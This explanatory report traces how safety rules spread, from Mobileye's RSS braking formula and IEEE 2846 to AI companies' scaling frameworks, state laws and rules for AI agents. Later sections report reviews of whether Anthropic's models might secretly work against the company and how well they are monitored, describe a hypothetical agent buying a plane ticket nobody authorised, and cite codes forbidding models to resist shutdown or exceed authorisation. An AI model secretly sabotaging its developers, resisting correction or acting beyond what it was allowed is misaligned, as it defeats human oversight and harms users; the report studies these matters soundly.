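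RSS replaces the mileage with a proof. It can't promise that a car will never be in an accident, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if its neighbours swerve into it. The aim is a car that never causes one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took the legal duty of care, which obliges people to act with reasonable care towards others, and turned it into five rules:

1. Do not hit someone from behind.
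2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give, and never take it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident whenever that is possible without causing another.

The mathematics is simplest for the first rule. Two cars drive in the same lane, and the one in front brakes hard. The one behind needs a moment to react, during which, at worst, it is still speeding up. Then it brakes as well. The safe distance is the gap that leaves the two cars just short of touching once both have stopped:

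d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. The response time ρ is how long the car behind takes to start braking, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. B is the hardest braking assumed for the car in front. If the formula gives a negative number, d is zero.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while reacting, and the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The formula subtracts the last term, the front car's braking distance, because it gives the rear car more room to stop. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 21 metres while reacting and 60.5 metres while braking. The front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 21 + 60.5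 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

As long as the gap is larger than d, the software may accelerate or brake the car at any rate up to its maximum. When the gap falls below d, the car has ρ seconds to start braking at b or harder, and it must keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that this prevents collisions considers one dangerous episode at a time. When an episode begins, the gap is just large enough for the worst case, so the required braking either restores a safe gap or stops the car short of the other one. The next episode begins under the same condition, so the same reasoning applies.

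Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, wrote out this rule for KeYmaera X, software that checks proofs about computer-controlled physical systems, and proved that the rule prevents collisions between two cars driving in the same direction. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that the rule is appealing partly because it reduces a question about the future to one that the car can answer now, just by comparing the present gap with d.

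A neural network that nobody can fully inspect may plan the route and lane changes, while a simple, separate program monitors the distance and can overrule the network. Intel (2019) recommended building cars this way. The arrangement resembles a payment system that rejects transfers above $5,000 regardless of the agent's request.

The separate program still needs accurate data on where the other car is. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) points out that RSS assumes a system that never malfunctions and detects every road user perfectly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues addressed sensing errors in another part of their design, using sensors that back each other up, so the proof about braking doesn't cover a pedestrian the cameras missed.

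### Who picks the numbers

Someone must choose ρ, a, b and B before the formula can give a distance. The table starts from the example above and changes one value at a time, with both cars at 20 m/s.

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None (ρ = 1 s, a = 2, b = 4, B = 8 m/s²) | 56.5 m |
| The rear car brakes harder (b = 6) | 36.3 m |
| The rear car reacts faster (ρ = 0.3 s) | 34.1 m |
| The front car might brake harder (B = 10) | 61.5 m |
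| The front car might stop dead (B infinite) | 81.5 m |

Physics limits some of these choices. A car can't brake at b = 6 on ice, and ρ depends partly on its computer. Within those limits, the choice depends on what people will accept. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe distance, a lane at this speed carries about 1,170 cars an hour with b = 4 and about 1,740 with b = 6. Carrying the extra 570 cars requires everyone to accept shorter gaps and possibly much rougher braking.

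B also determines who is to blame for a crash. Suppose a regulator sets B at 8 and the driver in front brakes at 9. The proof no longer applies, though the car behind may still avoid a crash by reacting faster or braking harder than the worst case. If the cars do crash, the car behind has complied with the rule as long as it kept its 56.5 metres and responded as required. If B were 10, the same car at the same distance would have been following too closely.

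Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged that a very large B would make the rule safer but traffic impossible, and wrote that regulation should fix the values. Mobileye's formula specifies which quantities matter, how they combine and what the car must do when the gap is too small, but not their values, so two governments could both adopt it and require distances that differ by a factor of two.

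### Intel's offer and Nvidia's rival

In October 2017 Shashua presented RSS at a conference in Seoul, where, according to Intel, he asked companies and policymakers to "collaboratively construct standards that definitively assign accident fault". The request made commercial sense because a manufacturer whose cars have no driver may have to answer for every crash, and Hasuo notes that unclear liability can keep companies out of the business. A definition of fault helps only if courts and competitors accept it, so RSS had some of the network value that economists associate with formats.

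By January 2019, Intel reported several adopters of RSS. The French supplier Valeo had agreed to work on standards based on it, and the Chinese technology company Baidu had released an open-source version. China ITS, a standards body, had approved a project chaired by Intel to build a standard on RSS, though the group still had to define the safety thresholds for Chinese traffic. A new research institute in Arizona planned to use RSS in its safety tests. Intel was reporting on its own partners, most of which had agreed to test, study or develop RSS.

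According to Mobileye, Intel and ten other firms, among them BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen, also included RSS in a joint safety paper, which ISO adopted as a technical report. Technical reports contain information but no requirements.

In March 2019 the chipmaker Nvidia announced a safety model of its own, the Safety Force Field. Within days, Shashua wrote in Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) that Nvidia had discussed a partnership in 2018, backed out, and then copied RSS under new names. He said Nvidia had renamed RSS's "dangerous situation" an "unsafe situation", its "proper response" a "safety procedure", and its "danger threshold" a "critical moment". He also wrote that Mobileye held intellectual property rights in RSS. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered the next day that Shashua was "wrong in this matter", according to *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same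 Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO* (Baumer, 2019). Huang said that both firms used mathematics to avoid collisions but by different methods, and that the field needed more ideas.

If Shashua was right, the episode is evidence against the hypothesis that terms spread more easily than limits. Nvidia would have adopted the substance of its rival Mobileye's standard in under two years without adopting the vocabulary. Nvidia had an obvious reason to avoid a competitor's terms, and Mobileye's mention of property rights may have added to its reluctance. A committee could offer both firms neutral terms.

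### What the committee did to the formula

The committee belonged to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, or IEEE, a professional body that also writes standards. Intel's *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safe Automated Vehicle Decision-Making* announced the project in December 2019. The standard, IEEE 2846, would define a mathematical model for a car's decisions, and local governments could adjust the model. It would also include a test method and tools for checking whether a car conformed. Intel's Jack Weast would lead the work, which would start from RSS, and Intel expected a first version within a year. Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* suggested that the project might vindicate Mobileye against Nvidia, or take the politics out of RSS by making it vendor-neutral.

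The group first met on 30 January 2020 at an Intel site in San Jose, where Intel presented RSS and Nvidia presented its Safety Force Field. The minutes, published by IEEE (2020), record that both companies had patents or pending patents on their models and promised to send IEEE formal letters about the patents. They also record a proposal to seek agreement on reasonable assumptions "outside the context of any specific formal model", because nearly all such models need these assumptions. Members from Intel, Uber, Waymo and elsewhere took on the job of narrowing the project's scope.

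By June the project had a new title, without the word "formal". A status report from IEEE (2020) described a standard that would list minimum assumptions, identify ways to verify conformance and define one example model. A task force was looking for features common to RSS, Nvidia's model and a third called Rulebooks. IEEE approved the standard in March 2022 and published it in April. The working group still had "Formal Model" in its name in January 2023, according to slides from IEEE (2023). Later that year *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), a survey, still described a future standard that would define a mathematical model.

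| | Announced in December 2019 | Planned in mid-2020 | Published in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject in the title | A formal model for safety in a vehicle's decisions | Assumptions for models | Assumptions in models |
| Safety model | One mathematical model | One example that meets the standard | No required model |
| Values | Adjustable by local governments | A minimum set of assumptions | A minimum set of assumptions, without values |
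| Testing | A method and tools to assess a car | Methods to verify conformance | Suggested methods, with no pass mark |

The mandatory part of the published standard requires quite little. An overview from IEEE (2022) covers seven common situations, such as following another vehicle, passing a cyclist and approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each, the standard lists what a developer must consider about how other road users might move. When a car follows another, the only entry is that the vehicle in front brakes no harder than some maximum, which is Mobileye's B. When someone is driving behind the car, the entries are that driver's maximum acceleration, minimum braking and longest response time, which correspond to a, b and ρ in the formula.

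The committee therefore kept all four of Mobileye's parameters but dropped the requirement to combine them as Mobileye did. Developers may use them in RSS, Nvidia's model or something else, since a "safety-related model" under the standard can be anything from an equation to a set of conceptual rules. The committee also kept the idea that a car should plan for a reasonable worst case. The standard defines behaviour as "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate.

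Other elements of RSS moved to the optional part of the standard. According to that part, the models under review generally define a hazardous situation and a proper response to it, and distinguish the road user who creates a danger from the one who responds. A company can ignore these observations and still meet the standard. The required part also leaves out the assignment of fault, which Shashua had called "the key" in 2017.

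IEEE's minutes don't record why the members preferred this version. Nvidia is unlikely to have welcomed a standard built on the model it was accused of copying, and firms with their own safety software would have had to rework that software. Listing assumptions required far less of everyone. It may also have been the better engineering choice, because no single model had yet been proven on the road.

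### Blanks for regulators to fill

Weast said that governments should now supply the numbers. In an interview for IEEE SA's *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles*, he compared the job to choosing a speed limit, which also represents a level of risk that society accepts. The working group's overview called IEEE 2846 the only standard that provided "a framework for acceptable risk". That description is generous, because the standard sets no pass mark. IEEE's page on the working group says that the standard doesn't guarantee a system's overall safety and excludes perception errors.

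In January 2022 the working group knew of only two such assumptions in regulation. German rules allowed a car to assume that a vehicle in front would brake at no more than 10 m/s². The second, weaker example is the UN regulation on lane keeping, which treats braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre but refers only to the automated car's own braking.

The same UN regulation forbids an automated car from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) notes that the regulation does not quantify either term, so a developer and the authority that approves its car may disagree about what the terms require. Regulators and the IEEE committee both use the phrase but have mostly left it undefined.

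Measurement alone won't fill the gap. The working group reviewed 30 technical documents on how road users move and found maximum pedestrian speeds ranging from 1.8 m/s for walking to 12.4 m/s for someone running across a junction. The higher figure is about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter, and a car designed to allow for that speed from everyone on the pavement could hardly drive through a town.

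Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to derive the limits from almost three hours of drone video of traffic at a university campus in Aachen, using the most extreme behaviour in each situation as the limit. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the one in front was about 2 m/s², a fifth of the German figure. With B = 2 and the other values as before, the formula gives a safe distance of zero for two cars at 20 m/s. The proof doesn't hold there, because it requires B to be larger than b, and no sensible driver would follow that closely. Presumably nobody had to make an emergency stop in front of another car during the recording, so someone still has to decide how rare an event a car should prepare for.

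In April 2025, IEEE published guidance on making that decision, IEEE 3321. It describes ways to choose and check values for different safety targets, so whoever applies it must still choose the target. A May 2026 amendment to the original standard adds lane changes and more types of road user.

Engineers use the framework. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places IEEE 2846 among the current safety standards for automated driving, and proposes a counterpart that would specify what other road users may expect from an automated car. There is less evidence that carmakers use it. A status report from IEEE (2026) lists the working group's eight voting members as Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. No traditional carmaker is among them, and neither is Intel or Mobileye. Four more firms, which the report doesn't name, take part without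 a vote, and companies can apply a standard without sitting on its committee. Weast stepped down as chair in 2022 when he took a new post at Intel, and Francesca Favaro of Waymo now leads the group on an interim basis.

The report mentions no regulator that has set values for the assumptions. The US Department of Transportation, which adopted SAE's levels less than three years after they first appeared, occasionally attends the IEEE group's meetings as an observer.

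## 2023–2026: How AI companies' safety frameworks were copied and written into law

The committee that rewrote Mobileye's braking rule kept its parameters but left their values blank. Something similar happened to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which the AI developer Anthropic published in September 2023. The policy listed abilities that would make an AI model dangerous, and the safeguards Anthropic had to have in place before training or releasing a model with those abilities. Rival developers, an international summit, the European Union and three American states have since adopted this arrangement, but they let companies set nearly all the thresholds. Anthropic gave up the strictest part, its commitment to pause, in February 2026.

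These frameworks restrict what a company may do with a model, while separate rules cover what an agent may decide for its users. The two nearly overlap in one threshold, for models that can take over AI research. That threshold is also the best example of how the mechanism works and how it has changed.

### How a capability threshold works

The company names a dangerous capability and decides which safeguards a model with that capability would need. It then tests its models for the capability, and stops training or releasing stronger ones if the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The system's original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

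A model can cross a threshold between two tests, so the tests need a margin. In 2023 Anthropic promised to test at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, and at least every three months. It also promised a sixfold buffer, so the tests should give warning well before a model reached the threshold.

A year later Anthropic listed where it had fallen short. One round of tests was three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the buffer. The company judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. It then extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led to rushed work, and dropped the fixed buffer, because nobody could yet predict one reliably. Both reasons are sensible, but a company is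 under less pressure to meet a rule if it can rewrite the rule after missing it.

The threshold for autonomous work has changed even more. In 2023 it was "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to spread to other computers and keep running without help. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced that to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, and added a threshold for AI research. In March 2025 it split the new threshold in two. If a model could fully automate entry-level research, the company would have to explain in writing how the model might pursue goals its developers didn't intend, and what they had done about it. If a model dramatically accelerated AI progress, the company would need security good enough to stop governments from stealing the model.

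By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to tell whether its models had reached the lower threshold. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but admitted that this judgement was more subjective than it would like, and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, sets a threshold that can be crossed in two ways. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to double in speed, with automated research plausibly playing a large part. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, progress is 9-fold. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, which is 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double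 the speed of progress.

The doubling must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Since July, steady or slowing progress has not counted, even if Anthropic believes progress would be far slower without AI. The company says the threshold is difficult to put into practice, and has revised it four times.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, credits Anthropic's policy with prompting both. METR, an outside evaluation group then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea behind the policy and promoted it to other companies the month Anthropic published the policy.

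Both rivals adopted the sequence of capability, test and safeguard. They also came to track AI research as a separate danger, but defined it differently.

| Framework | Lower threshold for AI research | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Fully automates entry-level research work | Dramatically accelerates AI scaling |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
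| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Speeds up AI progress substantially compared with the past | Fully automates the work of any AI research team at Google, at a similar cost |

A laboratory that is moving twice as fast because of AI may have crossed Anthropic's current AI research threshold but, on speed alone, would be well short of OpenAI's upper one. An outsider who hears that a company has "not reached its AI research threshold" therefore has to look up how that company defines it.

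Some of the copying was probably imitation under uncertainty, one of the three pressures DiMaggio and Powell described. In 2023 nobody knew how to manage a danger that no model yet posed, and a competitor's framework was a convenient place to start.

An escape clause also spread between companies. In a footnote to the October 2024 version of its framework, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that following its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols. Two months later, OpenAI said it could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection, but promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than that competitor.

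### The Seoul commitments and the European code

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments persuaded companies to promise such frameworks publicly. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to twenty. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, to explain what they would do on reaching them, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. This last commitment is a general version of Anthropic's pause, and each company decides which risks are intolerable.

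By November 2025, eight of the twenty had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). Writing a framework is easy compared with halting a model, so a 60% completion rate is rather low.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the other twelve against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%, so the companies had not thoroughly copied each other's better ideas. Hardly any had put a number on the risk they would accept or stated clearly which capabilities would make them pause development.

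Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation, which has had decades of practice. Their more damaging finding is that many commitments are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them. However, the scores are based on companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

Wang and colleagues scored companies on how well they kept their promises to the White House. The six highest scorers, all at 66% or more, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical reports on how to implement safety frameworks. The Forum may have helped its members comply. But companies that signed in the first wave, in July 2023, also scored higher than later ones, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices fitted the promises better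 from the start.

The European Union made the frameworks a way to comply with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter has to write a framework covering at least four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It may go ahead with the model only if it judges the risk acceptable by its own criteria. The developer sends the framework to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary only where that helps to manage the risk.

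Europe therefore specified the dangers but left companies to set the thresholds, much as the IEEE standard listed assumptions without giving their values. The AI Office can still object that a company's criteria are inadequate, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show the AI Office that it meets the Act's requirements in some other way.

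### Three American states

Legislators in California and New York tried to limit which models developers could release. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, that has no such ban. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53.

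California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and take in over $500 million a year. They must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The framework has to describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and what it does when a model reaches them. California doesn't set the thresholds itself or require a pause, but it can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Illinois's SB 315 was signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

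| Rule | What it takes from the company frameworks | Who sets the thresholds | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Thresholds, safeguards and a promise to stop | The company | A public promise, with no penalty |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Risk tiers, safeguards and a duty to proceed only if the risk is acceptable | The company, for risks the code names | Review by the AI Office and possible fines under the AI Act |
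| California SB 53, in force 2026 | A published framework with thresholds and safeguards | The company | Fines for breaking the framework; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, in force 2027 | Much the same as California | The company | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, in force 2027 | Much the same as California | The company | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

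The two abandoned bans are the most direct evidence so far that it is politically easier to require companies to publish limits than to impose limits on them. The evidence is imperfect because "unreasonable risk" was vague, and companies feared that a court would decide its meaning only after a disaster.

Laws that fine companies for breaking their own promises also discourage them from promising much. Anthropic now handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in documents separate from its RSP. It says it wants the RSP to concentrate on the gravest risks instead of growing to cover every legal duty. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objects that the separate "frontier compliance framework" is weaker and has no binding provisions on the models Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's wider criticism with a list of steps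 Anthropic had taken to its own disadvantage, including its support for SB 53. Mowshowitz reports the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's stated reason and the risk of fines could both explain the split, but if Calvin has read the framework correctly, the document a California court would enforce contains fewer promises than the RSP.

### Anthropic gives up its commitment to pause

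In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced it with a third version that separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own.

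Anthropic's argument is the one behind the payment cap in the ten-firm game. The danger to the public depends on every developer, so a company that pauses while others continue takes a loss without removing the danger. Pausing might make things worse, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

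Part of Anthropic's commitment to delay remains, but it depends on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is alone in developing a model past the AI research threshold, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good. The most likely situation may be that several companies are close together with uneven safeguards. Neither promise would then apply, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

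Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has given up hard barriers and will now release models whenever its own arguments satisfy it. A rule that weakens under competitive pressure is also least useful when a company most needs it. Anthropic can reply that no developer had yet faced the choice the old promise was meant to settle, and that admitting a promise is too strong is better than breaking it later. That is fair, but it also means Anthropic dropped the industry's strictest rule before anyone learned whether a company would follow it.

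The change soon had practical consequences. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't crossed the AI research threshold. The next day the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors in a regulatory filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

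Under the 2025 policy, dramatic acceleration would have required protection against theft by governments. In the current policy, Anthropic recommends roughly that level of security to the industry. In its own plan, it promises ambitious security research, extensive logging of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and public reports on the results.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised its security and safety requirements and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that six weeks was a substantial delay when leading American companies are often only months apart. So Anthropic did pause, in a small way, though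 no rule required it to. It chose the length of the pause and can end it when it likes. In the same post, Amodei asked for laws that would let regulators block the training or release of a model, which none of the three state laws does.

### Can outsiders check a framework?

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months to explain why it considers its models safe enough. METR has reviewed parts of them and found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

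In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined whether the company's models might secretly work against it. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested.

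That last finding is the most useful for judging frameworks, because a member of the public could not have reached it. Even the reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had much more access for a second review in November, including data on unreleased models and interviews with staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the research threshold by 15 July. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. In the policy's own example, a factor of 1.97 means about 76-fold progress in a year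 and a factor of 2 means 81-fold, a difference probably smaller than the error in the estimates. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

So two groups with the same data and the same definition could not settle whether a threshold had been met, and outside readers have less information. Anthropic redacted much of METR's work, including forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence behind its November announcement. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details would show competitors how to go faster.

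The RSP requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. The November announcement may not have triggered that duty because it concerned future models. Anthropic must also arrange a review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that approves the choice of reviewers, asks for one, but that review may be private. Illinois's audits will not depend on the company's choice. But where the law lets the developer set the thresholds, an auditor must test compliance mostly against the developer's own text. Audits of the chemical industry's Responsible Care codes had the same weakness.

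### Competition law and the Paris Call

Even if no company can sustain a limit alone, competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on one. An agreement between the leading developers to hold back stronger models would restrict what they sell and slow innovation, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition led to shoddy and dangerous work. The court answered that Congress had chosen competition, and that an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was unsafe.

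In a 2021 case, the European Commission punished carmakers for agreeing on limits but not for agreeing on a format. It fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over AdBlue, a liquid that removes pollutants from diesel exhaust. The carmakers had agreed on tank sizes and assured one another that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to their standardising the neck of the AdBlue tank so that every pump would fit. The comparison with an AI pause is imperfect, because the cartel made cars dirtier and a pause is supposed to make AI safer. But the case suggests why company lawyers would prefer a shared template for risk reports to a shared ceiling on capability.

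Companies can lawfully reach a common limit by each adopting it independently or by asking a government to impose it. Anthropic's promises to match careful competitors attempt the first, but they depend on knowing what rivals do in private, and exchanging that information directly could raise the same competition-law problem. Competition law probably isn't the main obstacle, since Anthropic blamed commercial pressure and a lack of regulation for the end of its pause.

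On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the list in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, shared principles of responsibility, and systems for exchanging information and early warnings. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that developers are to provide ways of interrupting their models, and that a public directory will list test results that aren't sensitive. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, and didn't specify what result would require anyone to interrupt a model.

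The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Nor did Britain or Japan, although their prime ministers took part in the meeting. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that states might monitor models in different ways. Only five of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments signed again in Paris. A signatory that held back a model after a bad test result would still be competing with companies that had not signed, such as Google.

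## 2023–2026: What AI companies' own rules let agents decide

Since late 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have published documents on what an agent may do with a user's inbox, files or bank account, and when it has to stop and ask. The companies agree that people should approve drastic actions and be able to stop an agent, but they mostly leave the limits to whoever deploys it. The permission settings in their products have also become similar, although the defaults still differ.

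### Five documents from four companies

OpenAI's rules came first, in December 2023. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical assistant whose user wants to bake a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead of ordering ingredients, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable. The deployer, the company that built the assistant on top of the model, could have required approval for purchases. The user could have kept the assistant away from their money, and the airline could have required a person's consent.

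Because each party can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues want the industry to agree on baseline practices for each, so that after an accident it is clear who failed to follow them. They suggest seven: test the agent on the task, restrict its actions and require approval for some, give it cautious defaults, show users what it is doing, monitor it automatically, make it traceable to a person, and make sure someone can turn it off. They list unanswered questions about each practice and make no firm recommendation about who should be liable for what.

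Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) is shorter and more closely tied to a specific product. It gives five principles (human control, transparency, alignment with what users expect, privacy, and security) and explains how Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, applies them. Anthropic's April 2026 follow-up, *Trustworthy agents in practice*, covers later design decisions. The February 2026 paper on delegation by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind discusses future markets in which agents hire one another, but doesn't describe how Google's own agents work.

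Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, released in September 2026, addresses the model itself. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and must count any violation of the code as a failure. Tom's Guide's *'People matter more than AI'* adds that a model may not expand its activity beyond what people have authorised. The company was not yet training models on the draft. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that it opened a six-week consultation and planned to revise the draft by the end of the year, to guide its models from 2027. Among other things, it asked the public where the language was "too loose to evaluate".

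A different Microsoft document with a similar name, the *AI Code of Conduct*, is already part of the company's contracts. It requires customers to put strong technical controls on the decisions and actions of the applications they build with Microsoft's AI services.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Anthropic, 2025 and 2026 | Google DeepMind, 2026 | Microsoft, 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | What the deployer and user allow; some, such as controlling weapons, perhaps never | In Claude Code, reading by default; changes need approval | Standing permission for routine, reversible tasks; temporary permission for high-stakes ones | Only what people have authorised, within absolute bans |
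| Escalation | Approval for high-stakes actions; questions when the goal is unclear | The same, plus approval of whole plans | A person or a full stop when a critical, irreversible task fails | Fail the task if finishing it would break a rule |
| Shutdown | The user can always stop the agent and any agents it started | The user can stop or redirect the agent at any time | Automatic withdrawal of permissions along the whole chain | The model never resists |
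| Records | A log of actions, with the agent's reasoning | A live checklist of planned steps | A permanent record of who delegated what to whom | Reasoning that reviewers can see |
| Responsibility | At least one person or company for each harm; the division is left open | Developers and customers share the work of securing an agent; no rule on liability | Follows the contracts between agents' owners | Customers must control their applications, under the separate contract terms |

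The companies differ most on what an agent should do when it can't continue. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of guessing. Microsoft wants the model to fail the task, which is safer than finding a way around the rule but can leave the user worse informed. An accounts-payable agent that can't approve a $6,200 invoice should send it to the finance department with an explanation, because if it only reported failure, someone would have to work out what went wrong.

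Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent arranging a five-person meeting. If the user stops it after it has invited two people, those two still expect a meeting. They suggest that the agent prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a script that tells the invitees it has stopped. They also say that shutting down may sometimes do more harm than good, for example when a malfunctioning agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency. Microsoft's "never" is simpler to test, and it makes no exception for a faulty agent that mistakes its own task for an emergency.

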